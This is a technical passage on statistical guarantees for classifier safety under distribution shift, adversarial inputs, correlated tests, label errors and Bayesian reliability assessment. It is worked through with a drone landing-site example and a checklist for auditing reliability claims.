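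The formula can badly underestimate the risk from frozen ponds, which are smooth, because the assumed density for unsafe sites assigns almost no probability to roughness near zero. For sites with a roughness below 1.5 cm, the formula gives an average risk of about 1 in 30 million. If ponds make up 1 in 10,000 of all sites and all have a roughness below 1.5 cm, the true average is about 1 in 600. The company's sample would probably contain no ponds, so it would not reveal the error.

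When the densities are unknown, Carlevaro and colleagues approximate Γ by jointly training several support vector machines that weight the two kinds of error differently but share a boundary shape. In a simulation with normally distributed data and a limit of 5% on unsafe cases accepted, three versions accepted between 0% and 0.9%, compared with 0.9% for the exact region. The user can then obtain a guarantee by setting the offset with probabilistic scaling, but this again bounds the joint risk, not the risk at each site.

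### Random noise around one input

Sometimes the analyst knows how an input varies because a computer can generate the variation. In *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, Anderson and Sojoudi add random noise to one input. They need to be able to sample the noise but don't need a formula for it. Their certificate gives a lower bound on the probability that the network's output stays safe, for example that a classifier keeps the right label.

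Anderson and Sojoudi assign each output a safety level, such as the score of the right class minus that of a competing class. Scenario optimization then fits a set to the outputs for noisy copies of an input, choosing the set whose lowest safety level is as high as possible. With confidence at least 1 − δ, this set contains a new output with probability at least 1 − ε. The network passes if every point in the set has a positive safety level. They find that this method can certify networks that fail when the tightest set is fitted first and its safety is checked afterwards. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to (1/ε)·ln(1/δ), as it does when safety is inferred from a series of tests with no failures.

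If the company only wants to know how often sensor noise changes one decision, the binomial bound is enough. The company can take the readings from a single accepted site, generate 3,000 noisy copies and run the classifier on each. If the classifier accepts them all, the company can be 95% confident that noise will make it reject that site at most 0.10% of the time. This guarantee covers one input, and it is possible because the company can draw as many noisy copies of that input as it likes.

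The result depends on the simulated noise being realistic. A simulation that varies each sensor separately would miss the effect of a fogged lens, which distorts many readings together. The certificate also offers no protection against an attacker, who would search for the rare disturbance that changes the decision. Anderson and Sojoudi treat worst-case inputs as a separate problem that needs different methods. And if the classifier has mistaken a frozen pond for a car park, it will probably make the same mistake on the noisy copies.

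## When deployment inputs come from a different distribution

Every bound so far assumes that future sites come from the distribution that the company sampled. Suppose the company now expands to a second city, where 10% of sites are floating pontoons, a kind that the first city doesn't have. The other 90% follow the old distribution. The joint risk in the new city is then at most

0.9 × 0.10% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 10.1%,

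because the 3,000 clean tests put no limit on the risk at pontoons. The classifier may in fact reject every pontoon, but no test result supports that claim. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give a medical example: a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19.

The simplest remedy is a new random sample. If surveyors visit 299 sites in the second city and find no unsafe site that the classifier accepts, the 1% bound holds there at 95% confidence. But labels can be expensive or unobtainable. Goldwasser and colleagues mention an online platform whose privacy rules forbid labeling users' private messages. Without new labels, the company has to assume some relation between the old distribution, P, and the new one, Q.

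### A cap on how much likelier inputs become

Suppose that no kind of site is more than Λ times as common in the new city as in the old one, and that sites with the same readings are unsafe equally often in both. Then

risk under Q ≤ Λ · risk under P.

If rooftops rise from 2% of sites to 10% and nothing else grows by a larger factor, Λ is 5 and the bound rises from 0.10% to 0.5%. To show that the new risk is below 1%, the company needs to show that the old risk is below 0.2%, which takes 1,497 clean tests instead of 299.

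Goldwasser and colleagues prove a version of this inequality that allows exceptions. They apply it to the inputs a classifier rejects, but the proof works for any set of inputs. If 1% of new sites belong to kinds that exceed the cap, the bound rises by 1 percentage point to 1.5%. The company can also enforce the cap by programming its drones to reject such sites, provided it can recognise them.

Somebody who knows both cities has to supply Λ, for example from land-use records. Unlabelled sites can show that a proposed value is too low. If 200 of 1,000 random sites in the new city are rooftops, rooftops are about ten times as common there as in the old city, and a cap of 5 is too low. But data can't confirm that a cap holds for every input. Frozen ponds might go from one site in a million to one in 10,000, a factor of 100, and there would still be a 90% chance of finding no ponds among the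 3,000 old sites and 1,000 new ones.

### Weighting the calibration set

A cap uses only the largest change. If the company knows the ratio of the new density to the old, w(x) = q(x)/p(x), for every site, it can correct its threshold more precisely. This correction requires covariate shift, meaning the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use the ratios as weights. For a new site x, calibration site i counts for a share

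w(X_i) / (w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(x))

of the total, and the new site counts for the rest. The threshold is the lowest score at which the new site and the unsafe calibration sites above the threshold together hold at most a share α of the weight. With equal weights this is the ordinary conformal threshold.

In the example, each rooftop has a weight of 5 and every other site a weight of 0.92, so the 3,000 calibration sites weigh 3,000 in total. For a newly proposed rooftop and a target of 1%, the allowance is 1% of 3,005, or about 30. The new rooftop counts for 5 of this, so the unsafe calibration sites above the threshold can weigh at most about 25 in total. That allows five rooftops or 27 other sites, whereas the unweighted method would allow 29 unsafe sites of any kind.

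Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from wing sections in an air stream. They aimed for prediction intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 90.2% coverage without a shift and 82.2% after they changed the mix of test cases. With the correct weights, coverage returned to 90.8%, but it varied more across random splits of the data.

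Coverage varies more because a few heavily weighted cases dominate the result. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each case. For the drones, this gives about 2,260 from the 3,000 sites. If rooftops rose to half of all sites, it would give only 235, because the 60 sampled rooftops would carry half the total weight.

The guarantee of Tibshirani and colleagues is an average over calibration sets. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives a guarantee that holds with high probability for the particular calibration set used. The method turns the old sample into a smaller sample from the new distribution. If no weight exceeds b, it keeps each calibration case with probability w/b, where w is the weight of that case. The kept cases are independent draws from Q, so the binomial bound applies to them.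 On average, n/b cases are kept.

With b = 5, the company keeps all 60 rooftops and about 540 other sites. If none of these 600 is a failure, the bound is 0.50%, no better than the cap alone gives. The weights help more when there are failures. Suppose the classifier had failed at ten of the 3,000 sites, none of them rooftops. The old bound would be 0.56%, and multiplying it by five gives 2.8%. The random selection would keep about two of the ten failures, and two failures in 600 tests give a bound of about 1.0%. The company may make the random selection only once, since otherwise it could repeat it until no failures remained.

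### When the weights are estimates

In practice the company has to estimate the weights by comparing unlabelled sites from the two cities. Park and colleagues allow for errors by taking an interval for each weight and using the worst combination of weights within those intervals. The guarantee then depends on every interval containing the true weight, and their way of constructing the intervals assumes smooth densities. In tests on nine shifts between image collections, their method stayed within the permitted error every time, while the existing methods they compared it with did not.

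*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) shows that weighted conformal prediction can fail badly when the weights have no upper limit or are estimated from data. If the new distribution has many cases in a region where the old sample has few or none, the usual estimates of the weights there are too high. The paper's remedy is to clip the weights at a maximum and aim for slightly higher coverage. Clipping too far can understate the risk. If the company clipped the rooftops' weight from 5 to 3, its calibration would represent a city with 6% rooftops instead of 10%, and the calculated risk could be up to four percentage points too low.

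*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) also gives the stricter kind of guarantee, which holds for the calibration set in hand. It does so without discarding cases at random, and extends the result to estimated weights.

Unlabelled data can't show whether the covariate-shift assumption holds. If snow hides the ponds in the new city, sites there are more dangerous than earlier sites with the same readings, and only a survey would reveal this. Sometimes it is more plausible to assume label shift, where unsafe sites become more or less common but look the same as before. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats label shift with the same weighting technique. Under this assumption, the earlier 1.0% limit on the share of unsafe sites that the classifier accepts still holds, so if unsafe sites rise from 10% to 30% of the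 total, the joint risk is at most 0.30%.

### Limits on the distance between distributions

The company may be unable to name weights but willing to assume that the two distributions are close. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of cases. It therefore adds directly to the risk:

risk under Q ≤ risk under P + total variation distance.

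Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance H instead. It is defined by H² = 1 − ∫√(pq) and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Here p and q describe inputs and labels together, so the labelling may change as well. If the square roots of the two densities are pictured as arrows of length 1, the distance fixes the angle between them, and this limits how much any average can change. For a loss that is either 0 or 1, their bound simplifies to

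risk under Q ≤ sin²(arcsin √ε + arccos(1 − ρ²)),

where ε is the bound on the old risk, ρ is the largest Hellinger distance allowed, and the two angles add up to at most 90°. For the drones, with ε = 0.10%, a ρ of 0.01 gives 0.21%, 0.05 gives 1.0% and 0.1 gives 3.0%.

The table compares the three assumptions, supposing that the company knows the exact size of each shift.

| Assumption | Rooftops rise from 2% to 10% | A new kind makes up 10% |
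|---|---|---|
| Cap on likelihood | 0.50% | No bound |
| Total variation | 8.1% | 10.1% |
| Hellinger distance | 4.4% | 12.0% |

The distances give weak guarantees for rooftops because they allow for the worst case, in which most of the added probability falls on sites where the classifier fails. The cap rules this out by limiting how much more likely any kind of site can become. But no finite cap can cover a new kind of site, because its probability has risen from zero.

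The Hellinger certificate treats the classifier as a black box and needs only the test results and a loss with a known maximum. Weber and colleagues could therefore apply it to large image and language networks such as EfficientNet-B7 and BERT. Most earlier certificates used the Wasserstein distance and required the model or its loss to be smooth, which is hard to establish for a large network. Weber and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to account for the finite sample, but for a yes/no loss the company can use the much tighter binomial bound.

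The company has to supply ρ from outside knowledge. Weber and colleagues point out that any continuous distribution is at Hellinger distance 1 from any finite sample, so the company can't simply use the raw data in place of the distribution. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) write in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* that, even in simple cases, the number of samples needed to test whether two distributions are close grows exponentially with the number of variables.

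The calculation is easier under label shift, where only the proportion of unsafe sites changes. If that proportion rises from 10% to 20%, the distance is 0.10 and the bound is 3.0%. But under label shift the joint risk can at most double, to 0.20%, so a company that believes in label shift should use that assumption directly.

### Scenario programs with an allowance for shift

In a distributionally robust scenario program, the design must meet the risk limit under every distribution within a chosen distance of the sampled distribution, P. If distance is measured in total variation, the engineer only has to aim for a lower risk under P. For a risk limit of 1% and a distance of at most 0.5 percentage points, a design with one variable needs 598 scenarios instead of 299. If the distance could be 1 point or more, no number of scenarios is enough.

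The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that cases have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Allowing for it changes the design as well as the sample size. Take the largest circle around a fixed centre that excludes all the unsafe sites, which bounds the joint risk at 0.10%, and shrink its radius by r. An unsafe site from the new distribution can fall inside the smaller circle only if its counterpart in the old distribution was inside the original circle or more than r away. If the average movement is at most ρ, at most a share ρ/r of sites move farther than r. Therefore

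joint risk under Q ≤ 0.10% + ρ/r.

With ρ = 0.01 and r = 1, in the units of the circle, the bound is 1.1%. A larger r lowers the bound but makes the drones reject more sites.

This argument assumes that sites keep their labels as they move. It suits changes such as a new sensor that reads slopes slightly differently. If bench tests show that the new sensor is never off by more than r, no site moves farther than r, and the bound stays at 0.10%. Bench tests can't detect a change in the sites themselves.

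### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues place no limit on the difference between the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q, but they let the classifier abstain. In their model, which they call PQ learning, the learner receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. The classifier must make few errors on the inputs from Q that it accepts, and it must reject few inputs from P. There can be no fixed limit on how many inputs from Q it rejects, because they might all be unfamiliar.

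Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. It trains a classifier h that makes no errors on the labelled sites.
2. It searches the same class of rules for a rival that agrees with h on every labelled site but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the new sites, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. If it finds a rival, it rejects every site on which the two disagree and searches again.
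4. If it finds none, it stops and uses h for the remaining sites.

Suppose the class contains the true rule. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the new sites, the true rule would be a rival, so the algorithm could not have stopped. The algorithm never rejects a labelled site, because every rival gives the same label as h there. If the class of rules is simple enough, the algorithm also seldom rejects other sites from the old city, because they resemble the labelled ones.

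With n labelled and n unlabelled inputs and a class of VC dimension d, the error on new inputs is at most 2ε* and the rejection rate on old ones at most ε*, with confidence 1 − δ, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For a linear rule with ten readings, d is 11, and 3,000 sites give an error limit ε* of 52%, which is too high to be useful. Lowering it to 10% requires about 490,000 labelled sites and as many unlabelled ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the √(d/n) rate is unavoidable in general. Without a shift, the error can fall at the faster rate of d/n, apart from logarithmic factors.

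The company can trade a lower error rate for a higher rejection rate, or the reverse. For a rule with a single threshold and 3,000 sites of each type, a version of the theorem that applies to the new sites the company already has limits errors to 10% and rejections of familiar sites to 8.5%. Lowering the error limit to 1% raises the rejection limit to 84%.

The guarantee requires one rule in the class to be right in both cities. If frozen ponds and car parks give identical readings, no such rule exists. When the best rule errs on a fraction η of each distribution, no learner can guarantee that the error and rejection rates are both below √(η/8), which is about 3.5% when η = 1%. Rejectron also needs a program that finds the best-fitting rule in the class, and this search can take impractically long even for simple classes.

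Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten lowercase letters and added capitals to the test set. A simplified version of their method trained a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and rejected those that looked new. It achieved a low error while rejecting few familiar letters. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies abstention to imitation learning, in which a machine copies an expert's actions and has to stop when its surroundings behave differently.

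### Accepting or rejecting a whole population

In 2023, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proposed a cruder kind of abstention, called testable learning with distribution shift. The learner examines unlabelled sites from the new city, then either rejects the whole city or outputs a classifier with a guaranteed bound on its error there. It must accept, with high probability, if the inputs in both cities have the same distribution, but it may reject after any change, even a harmless one.

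Their main test compares moments, which are averages of products of the readings. Suppose one polynomial is never above the true rule, another is never below it, and the gap between them is small on average in the old city. If the moments in the new city match, the gap is small there too, so a polynomial that fits the old labels also fits the new ones. The method assumes nothing about the new distribution but requires the old one to have a known form, such as a normal distribution. It is also slow. For linear rules with noisy labels, the running time is of order d to the power 1/ε², where d is now the number of variables and logarithmic factors are left out. For a 10% error, that power is about 100.

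A test that uses only unlabelled inputs can't detect a change in how labels relate to inputs. The guarantees therefore include a term λ, the smallest sum of error rates in the two cities that any single rule in the class can achieve. If the best rule errs on 0.1% of old sites and, because of snow, on 5% of new ones, λ is 5.1%. If the readings from the two cities matched perfectly, the learner would accept the new city despite these errors. Stavropoulos (2026) notes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that λ generally can't be estimated without labels from the new distribution.

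Stavropoulos improves the rest of the bound. Earlier guarantees added λ, the best achievable training error and a small ε. The new method trains a classifier h so that, for every rule f in the class,

disagreement of h and f on new inputs ≤ error of f on old inputs + ε.

Both sides depend only on data the learner has. Let f be the rule that attains λ. The error of h in the new city is at most the error of f there plus the disagreement between h and f, which adds up to λ + ε. If the cities are identical and the best rule errs 1% of the time, the guarantee falls from 3% to 2%, plus ε.

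Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without assumptions about the distributions, rejecting whole populations is computationally equivalent to judging each input, although it looks easier. When the learner rejects a population, it has found a way to distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs, at least weakly. The proof uses these distinctions repeatedly to divide the inputs into regions. It rejects the regions that consist almost entirely of new inputs and uses the learner's classifiers in the others.

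The equivalence also implies that, without assumptions about the old distribution, learning even linear rules in this way is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory that many researchers believe is intractable. Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that this difficulty disappears for linear rules if the learner, before seeing the new inputs, can request labels for inputs it chooses.

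Other recent work keeps an assumption about the old distribution and looks for faster methods. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient algorithms for neural networks that predict numbers, provided the old distribution has thin tails. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) returns to judging each input. Its filter looks for polynomials that are much larger on average over the new inputs than over the old ones, and rejects the inputs that cause the difference.

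Their guarantee shows what it costs to reject little. Let η now be the permitted rejection rate on old inputs. The error on accepted new inputs is at most

λ_test + (λ_train + best training error)/η + ε,

where λ_train and λ_test are the two parts of λ. If λ_train and the best training error are both 0.1%, the middle term is 2% when the learner may reject 10% of familiar inputs and 20% when it may reject only 1%.

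### Inputs on which all consistent rules agree

A stricter form of abstention gives a guarantee for each input. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues consider all the rules in a class that fit the labelled data without error. If one of these rules is the true one, any label they all agree on must be correct. If two of them disagree about an input, either could be right, so no learner can guarantee a label for that input.

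Suppose a site is safe exactly when its roughness is below some unknown limit. The roughest safe site in the sample measures 4.1 cm and the smoothest unsafe one 4.3 cm. The limit lies between these values, so the label of every site outside that gap is certain, whatever distribution the site comes from. With 3,000 sampled sites, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.16% of sites in the old city fall in the gap. Rejectron's general bounds are much looser for the same kind of rule. The share could be larger in the new city, but the company can measure it without labels.

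This certainty depends on the assumed form of the true rule. One frozen pond with a roughness of 0.5 cm would prove that assumption wrong, and the method would have declared the pond safe.

Balcan and colleagues also allow for an attacker who alters an input by a limited amount. If an attacker can change the roughness reading by up to 0.2 cm, the drone can still rely on readings below 3.9 cm. Their method guarantees that the label is correct, which the stability certificates for neighbourhoods of a tested input do not.

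### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An adversary looks for inputs on which the classifier fails. A thief who wants a drone to land in an unsafe place needs only one site that the classifier wrongly accepts, and can request it every day. The bound of 0.10% may hold for ordinary customers, but it doesn't limit how often the thief succeeds. Even if ordinary customers would choose that site only once in a billion requests, all of the thief's requests can be for it.

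The thief's sites aren't a random sample from any distribution fixed in advance. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) stresses that standard covariate shift requires the new distribution to be independent of the calibration data. The paper extends weighting to cases where the new distribution depends on the data, such as when an algorithm uses its own predictions to choose the next experiment. But the weights then have to reflect how the choice depends on the data, and we don't know this for a thief.

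A limit on the share of requests that are attacks restores a bound. If at most 1% of requests come from thieves and the rest follow the old distribution, the joint risk over all requests is at most 1.1%. The company might obtain such a limit by checking customers' identities, but it can't get one from site readings.

Rejectron's guarantee holds even against an adversary who knows the classifier and the algorithm, because the algorithm selects which inputs to reject after the adversary has submitted them. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with their handwritten letters. They took one misclassified image of each letter and added 3,000 almost identical copies to the test set. SelectiveNet, an existing abstaining classifier, misclassified the copies because it selects what to reject without analysing the new inputs as a group. The simplified version of their method could recognise and reject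 the copies. A drone that must decide at once can't wait for a batch, though the company could search each day's requests for suspicious clusters afterwards.

The same limits apply to a classifier that screens prompts for a language model. If reviewers label 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and find that the classifier let no harmful ones through, the binomial bound on the rate of such misses is again 0.10%, but only for future prompts from the same distribution. Users change that distribution in response to the classifier when they reword refused requests. Hiring people to attack the classifier measures how often those people succeed, but it doesn't bound the success rate of attackers with more skill or patience.

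## Checking a claimed guarantee

Suppose the drone company advertises that "99.9% of landings are safe, with 95% confidence" and cites its 3,000 clean tests. A reviewer can check this claim by working through six questions in order. A failure on any one of them undermines the claim.

| Question | Sign that the claim has failed |
|---|---|
| Which probability does the claim bound? | It gives a percentage without saying whether this is a share of all sites, accepted sites or unsafe sites |
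| How did the company draw the cases? | It has no record of a random selection, or the mix of sites differs from what customers propose |
| Were the cases independent? | Many cases share a flight, a street or a day |
| Was the classifier fixed before anyone used the data? | The certified version is newer than the test results |
| How many models or thresholds did the company try? | It reports one result and no number of attempts |
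| Who labelled the cases, and how often do they err? | Nobody has checked the labels against a more accurate method |

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists ten points that a reliability claim has to specify, including how severe each failure is and how long the claim stays valid.

### Tests designed to find faults

Engineers often test a system on the hardest cases they can think of. This finds faults but doesn't measure how often those faults cause failures in use. Zhao illustrates this with a study of nine IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure in 50 years, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in the same period.

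A set of ordinary cases can also have the wrong mix. In an evaluation that Zhao cites, the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed share of each kind of question. If the drone company surveyed sites only in summer, its sample would contain no frozen ponds. Engineers may test difficult cases more often, as long as they record how much more often and weight the results accordingly.

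### Thirty frames from each flight

Suppose the 3,000 cases are camera frames, 30 from each of 100 flights, and the classifier handles them all correctly. Treating the frames as independent gives a bound of 0.10%, but frames from the same flight are related, and counting each flight as one case raises the bound to 2.95%.

Only the higher bound holds without further assumptions. A classifier might fail on every frame in 2.9% of flights and on no frames in the rest. Its average risk per frame would be 2.9%, yet 100 random flights would all be free of failures slightly more than 5% of the time.

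Survey statisticians often use an intermediate figure, the number of cases divided by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. For the 3,000 frames, a correlation of 0.1 gives an effective sample size of about 770, and a correlation of 0.5 gives about 190. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that using this figure in the binomial formula is only a rough approximation. A clean record also has no failures from which to estimate ρ.

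The effect can be large in real data. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examines 25,028 rows that come from only 500 questions and finds a design effect of 30.8, so the effective sample size is about 810.

Cases that follow one another in time can also be related. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model with one extra parameter, the probability that a failure is followed by another. If that probability is 90%, failures come in bursts and most test campaigns fall between them, so a classifier with a risk of 0.10% passes 3,000 consecutive tests 74% of the time, compared with 5% if the tests were independent.

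### Repairs and repeated attempts

Suppose a classifier with a true risk of 0.3% fails at nine of the 3,000 sites. The engineers add a rule that rejects those nine sites and run the test again. The second test shows no failures, and the formula gives a bound of 0.10%, but the risk at new sites is still 0.3% because no new site matches the nine exceptions. A company that works this way will publish a false bound almost every time.

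Since the repair only rejects more sites, the 0.52% bound from the original nine failures still holds. To claim a lower risk, the company needs a fresh sample, unless it planned to use Pick-to-Learn from the start.

Unreported attempts also make a clean record weaker evidence of safety. If the company tests 20 classifiers that each have a 5% chance of a clean record, and they fail at unrelated sites, at least one will look clean about 64% of the time. Dividing δ among the 20 to account for this raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.20%. A reviewer can't detect missing attempts from the data, so the company should file its test plan before testing.

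### Mistaken labels

Every unsafe accepted site has either the label "unsafe" or, if the surveyors made a mistake, the label "safe", so

joint risk ≤ P(accepted and labelled unsafe) + P(unsafe but labelled safe).

If 10% of all sites are unsafe and the surveyors miss 2% of those, the second term is 0.20%, and the bound rises from 0.10% to 0.30%. Further tests by the same surveyors can lower only the first term.

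Checking the labels takes a lot of work. Suppose an engineer takes a random half of the sample, revisits the about 600 accepted sites in it with an error-free method, and finds them all safe. The joint risk is then at most 0.20%, the bound for 1,500 clean tests. To get back to 0.10%, the engineer would have to revisit all 1,200 accepted sites.

Extra judgements help less if the people or programs making them make the same mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to language models that judge the same item repeatedly. By the design effect formula, ten judgements with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones.

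Sometimes the correct label depends on what would have happened if the system had acted differently. If a safety monitor makes a car brake, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that engineers then have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, so the label depends on the simulation.

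### Rare harms and long missions

A bound of one in a million at 95% confidence requires three million tests without a failure. One surveyor testing 20 sites a day would need about 600 years to complete them. A classifier with a true risk of exactly one in a million would have only a 5% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true risk of about one in 28 million.

Small risks per use also add up over a mission. If each of 1,000 uses carries an independent risk of 0.1%, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Without independence, that probability could be as low as 0.1%, if one mission in 1,000 fails at every use and the rest never fail, or as high as 100%, if every mission contains exactly one failure. In this example, the risk per use gives no useful upper bound on the risk per mission.

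The company can avoid this problem by testing whole missions. If it runs 299 independently drawn missions without a failure, the risk per mission is at most 1% at 95% confidence, regardless of how the uses within a mission are related. With 1,000 uses per mission, this test requires 299,000 uses.

### Claims that start from a prior belief

Bayesian reliability assessment can support stronger claims from the same tests because it also uses earlier evidence, such as design reviews and the record of similar systems. The assessor expresses this evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown risk, and updates it with the test results. This yields a probability that the classifier's risk is below a given limit, which a binomial bound doesn't provide.

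Few assessors can justify a complete prior, and when failures are rare the result depends heavily on its shape. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, have the assessor state a goal g and the probability θ that the risk is no higher than g. Their method considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claimed limit b. If g is below b, the confidence after n clean tests is at least

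θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

The worst prior puts probability θ exactly at g and the rest just above b. A clean record is then the weakest possible evidence for telling good classifiers from bad ones.

Zhao and colleagues apply the formula to self-driving cars. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, but one who is 10% sure of this needs 476 million.

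The table applies the method to the drones, with a limit of 0.1%, a goal of 0.01% and 95% confidence. After a failure, the method also needs the lowest risk any classifier could have, here one in a billion.

| Method | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial bound | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| Conservative Bayesian, θ = 90% | 830 | about 14,600 |
| Conservative Bayesian, θ = 10% | 5,710 | about 18,900 |

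One failure removes the advantage of a strong prior because the worst prior is now one under which a good classifier would almost never fail. Salako and Muhammad show that if the assessor can't rule out that good classifiers never make one type of error, a single such error reduces confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. They also find that if the assessor doubts that the tests are independent, confidence first rises with the number of failure-free tests but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures might only mean that conditions stayed easy.

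The prior can account for most of a claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest probability, given such a partial prior, that the next m uses all succeed. If an assessor is 90% sure that the drones' risk is at most 0.01%, the probability that the next 1,000 uses all succeed is at least 81% before any tests and at least 89% after 3,000 tests without a failure. A reviewer should therefore ask what evidence supports the 90%, such as the share of similar classifiers that turned out to meet such a goal. If there is no good evidence, the binomial bound is the safer choice.

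### Results weighted by expected use

Another approach estimates the risk for many kinds of input and weights each estimate by how often that kind occurs. Software engineers call these frequencies the operational profile. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide the input space into small cells and assume that all inputs in a cell have the same correct label, so they can test many new inputs per cell without labelling each one.

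In an example with two variables and 62,500 cells, the average error rate was 0.30% when all cells counted equally and 0.49% when cells were weighted by use. The weighted rate was higher because inputs were most common near the class boundary, where errors were concentrated. However, the error rate on an ordinary test set was 1.8%. If the data represent actual use, as the method assumes, the weighted rate and the test error rate should be similar unless the test set was small.

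The way the method handles cells with no labelled data may explain part of the gap. It takes the classifier's own majority answer in such a cell as correct, so a classifier that accepted every frozen pond would get a perfect score in a cell of untested ponds. The published upper bound of 0.490% is also doubtful, unless the figure that the paper lists as a variance is really a standard deviation. The paper's formula gives about 0.9% when that figure is used as a variance.

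*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) tracks a separate guarantee for each driving situation, such as rain at night, and updates it during operation. It counts how often a component succeeds and fails in each situation, then turns the counts into an estimated success rate and an uncertainty of 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of cases. If the system assigns an 80% probability to rain, *CUBICS* adds 0.8 of a case to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. The overall estimate weights each situation by how often it occurs.

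In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 cycles, the estimates approached the true rates. Herd and colleagues then tested an object detector on BDD100K, a collection of road images. It found 65.3% of the 24,650 people in the images, but the results varied by situation:

| Situation | People | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
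| Rainy, night | 375 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure doesn't show that the detector found only five of 22 people in fog. An engineer who sees the separate figures can collect more data in fog or stop the car from driving in it.

These figures are estimates, though, not bounds with a stated confidence. The 25.0% comes from a prior that adds one success and one failure to the counts. Without a prior, the 95% binomial interval for five out of 22 is about 8% to 45%, which supports the same warning. Both calculations treat the 22 people as independent, although several may appear in the same image. Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that the number of situations multiplies as engineers add conditions, that old results keep their full weight even if performance changes, and that undefined situations get no estimate.

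### Monitoring in operation

A correct bound stops applying when the sites or the classifier change. The company can first monitor the share of proposed sites outside the tested region, which requires no labels. This share was 1.3% among the 10,000 unsurveyed sites, or about 13 per 1,000. Suppose the drones receive 200 proposals a day, so that a batch of 1,000 takes five days. An alarm set at 25 or more sites outside the region per batch would go off by chance about once in seven years. If the share rose to 4%, a batch would trigger the alarm about 99% of the time.

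This check can't detect changes that leave the readings the same, such as snow over ponds. To detect those, the company has to monitor outcomes. At a joint risk of 0.10%, it should expect about three unsafe landings in 15 days, or 3,000 proposals. At that risk, it would see seven or more about 3% of the time. If the risk had risen to 0.3%, it would have a 79% chance of seeing at least seven. But if people report only one unsafe landing in ten, collecting the same evidence takes five months. The company could avoid relying on reports by surveying a random sample of landing sites.

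Monitoring is much too slow for very rare harms. If a one-in-a-million risk of an unsafe landing tripled, the first unsafe landing would occur after 4.6 years on average.

A new version of the classifier needs new evidence, even if its developers expect an improvement. In Zhao and colleagues' self-driving example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. The new version needs another 19 million miles if the assessor is 99% sure that it is no worse than the old one, and 170 million if the assessor is only 80% sure.

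### An audit of the drone claim

The advertised claim, "99.9% of landings are safe, with 95% confidence", fails the first question because its 0.10% bound is a share of all proposed sites. Landings happen only at accepted sites, for which the bound is 0.25%.

Suppose the company can answer the next four questions well from its records. It used a random number generator to pick 3,000 proposals from a full year of orders in one city, so the cases don't cluster by street or season. It fixed version 4 of the classifier before the survey began, and its test plan specified one model and one threshold. The 0.25% bound is then valid, but only for that city and version 4.

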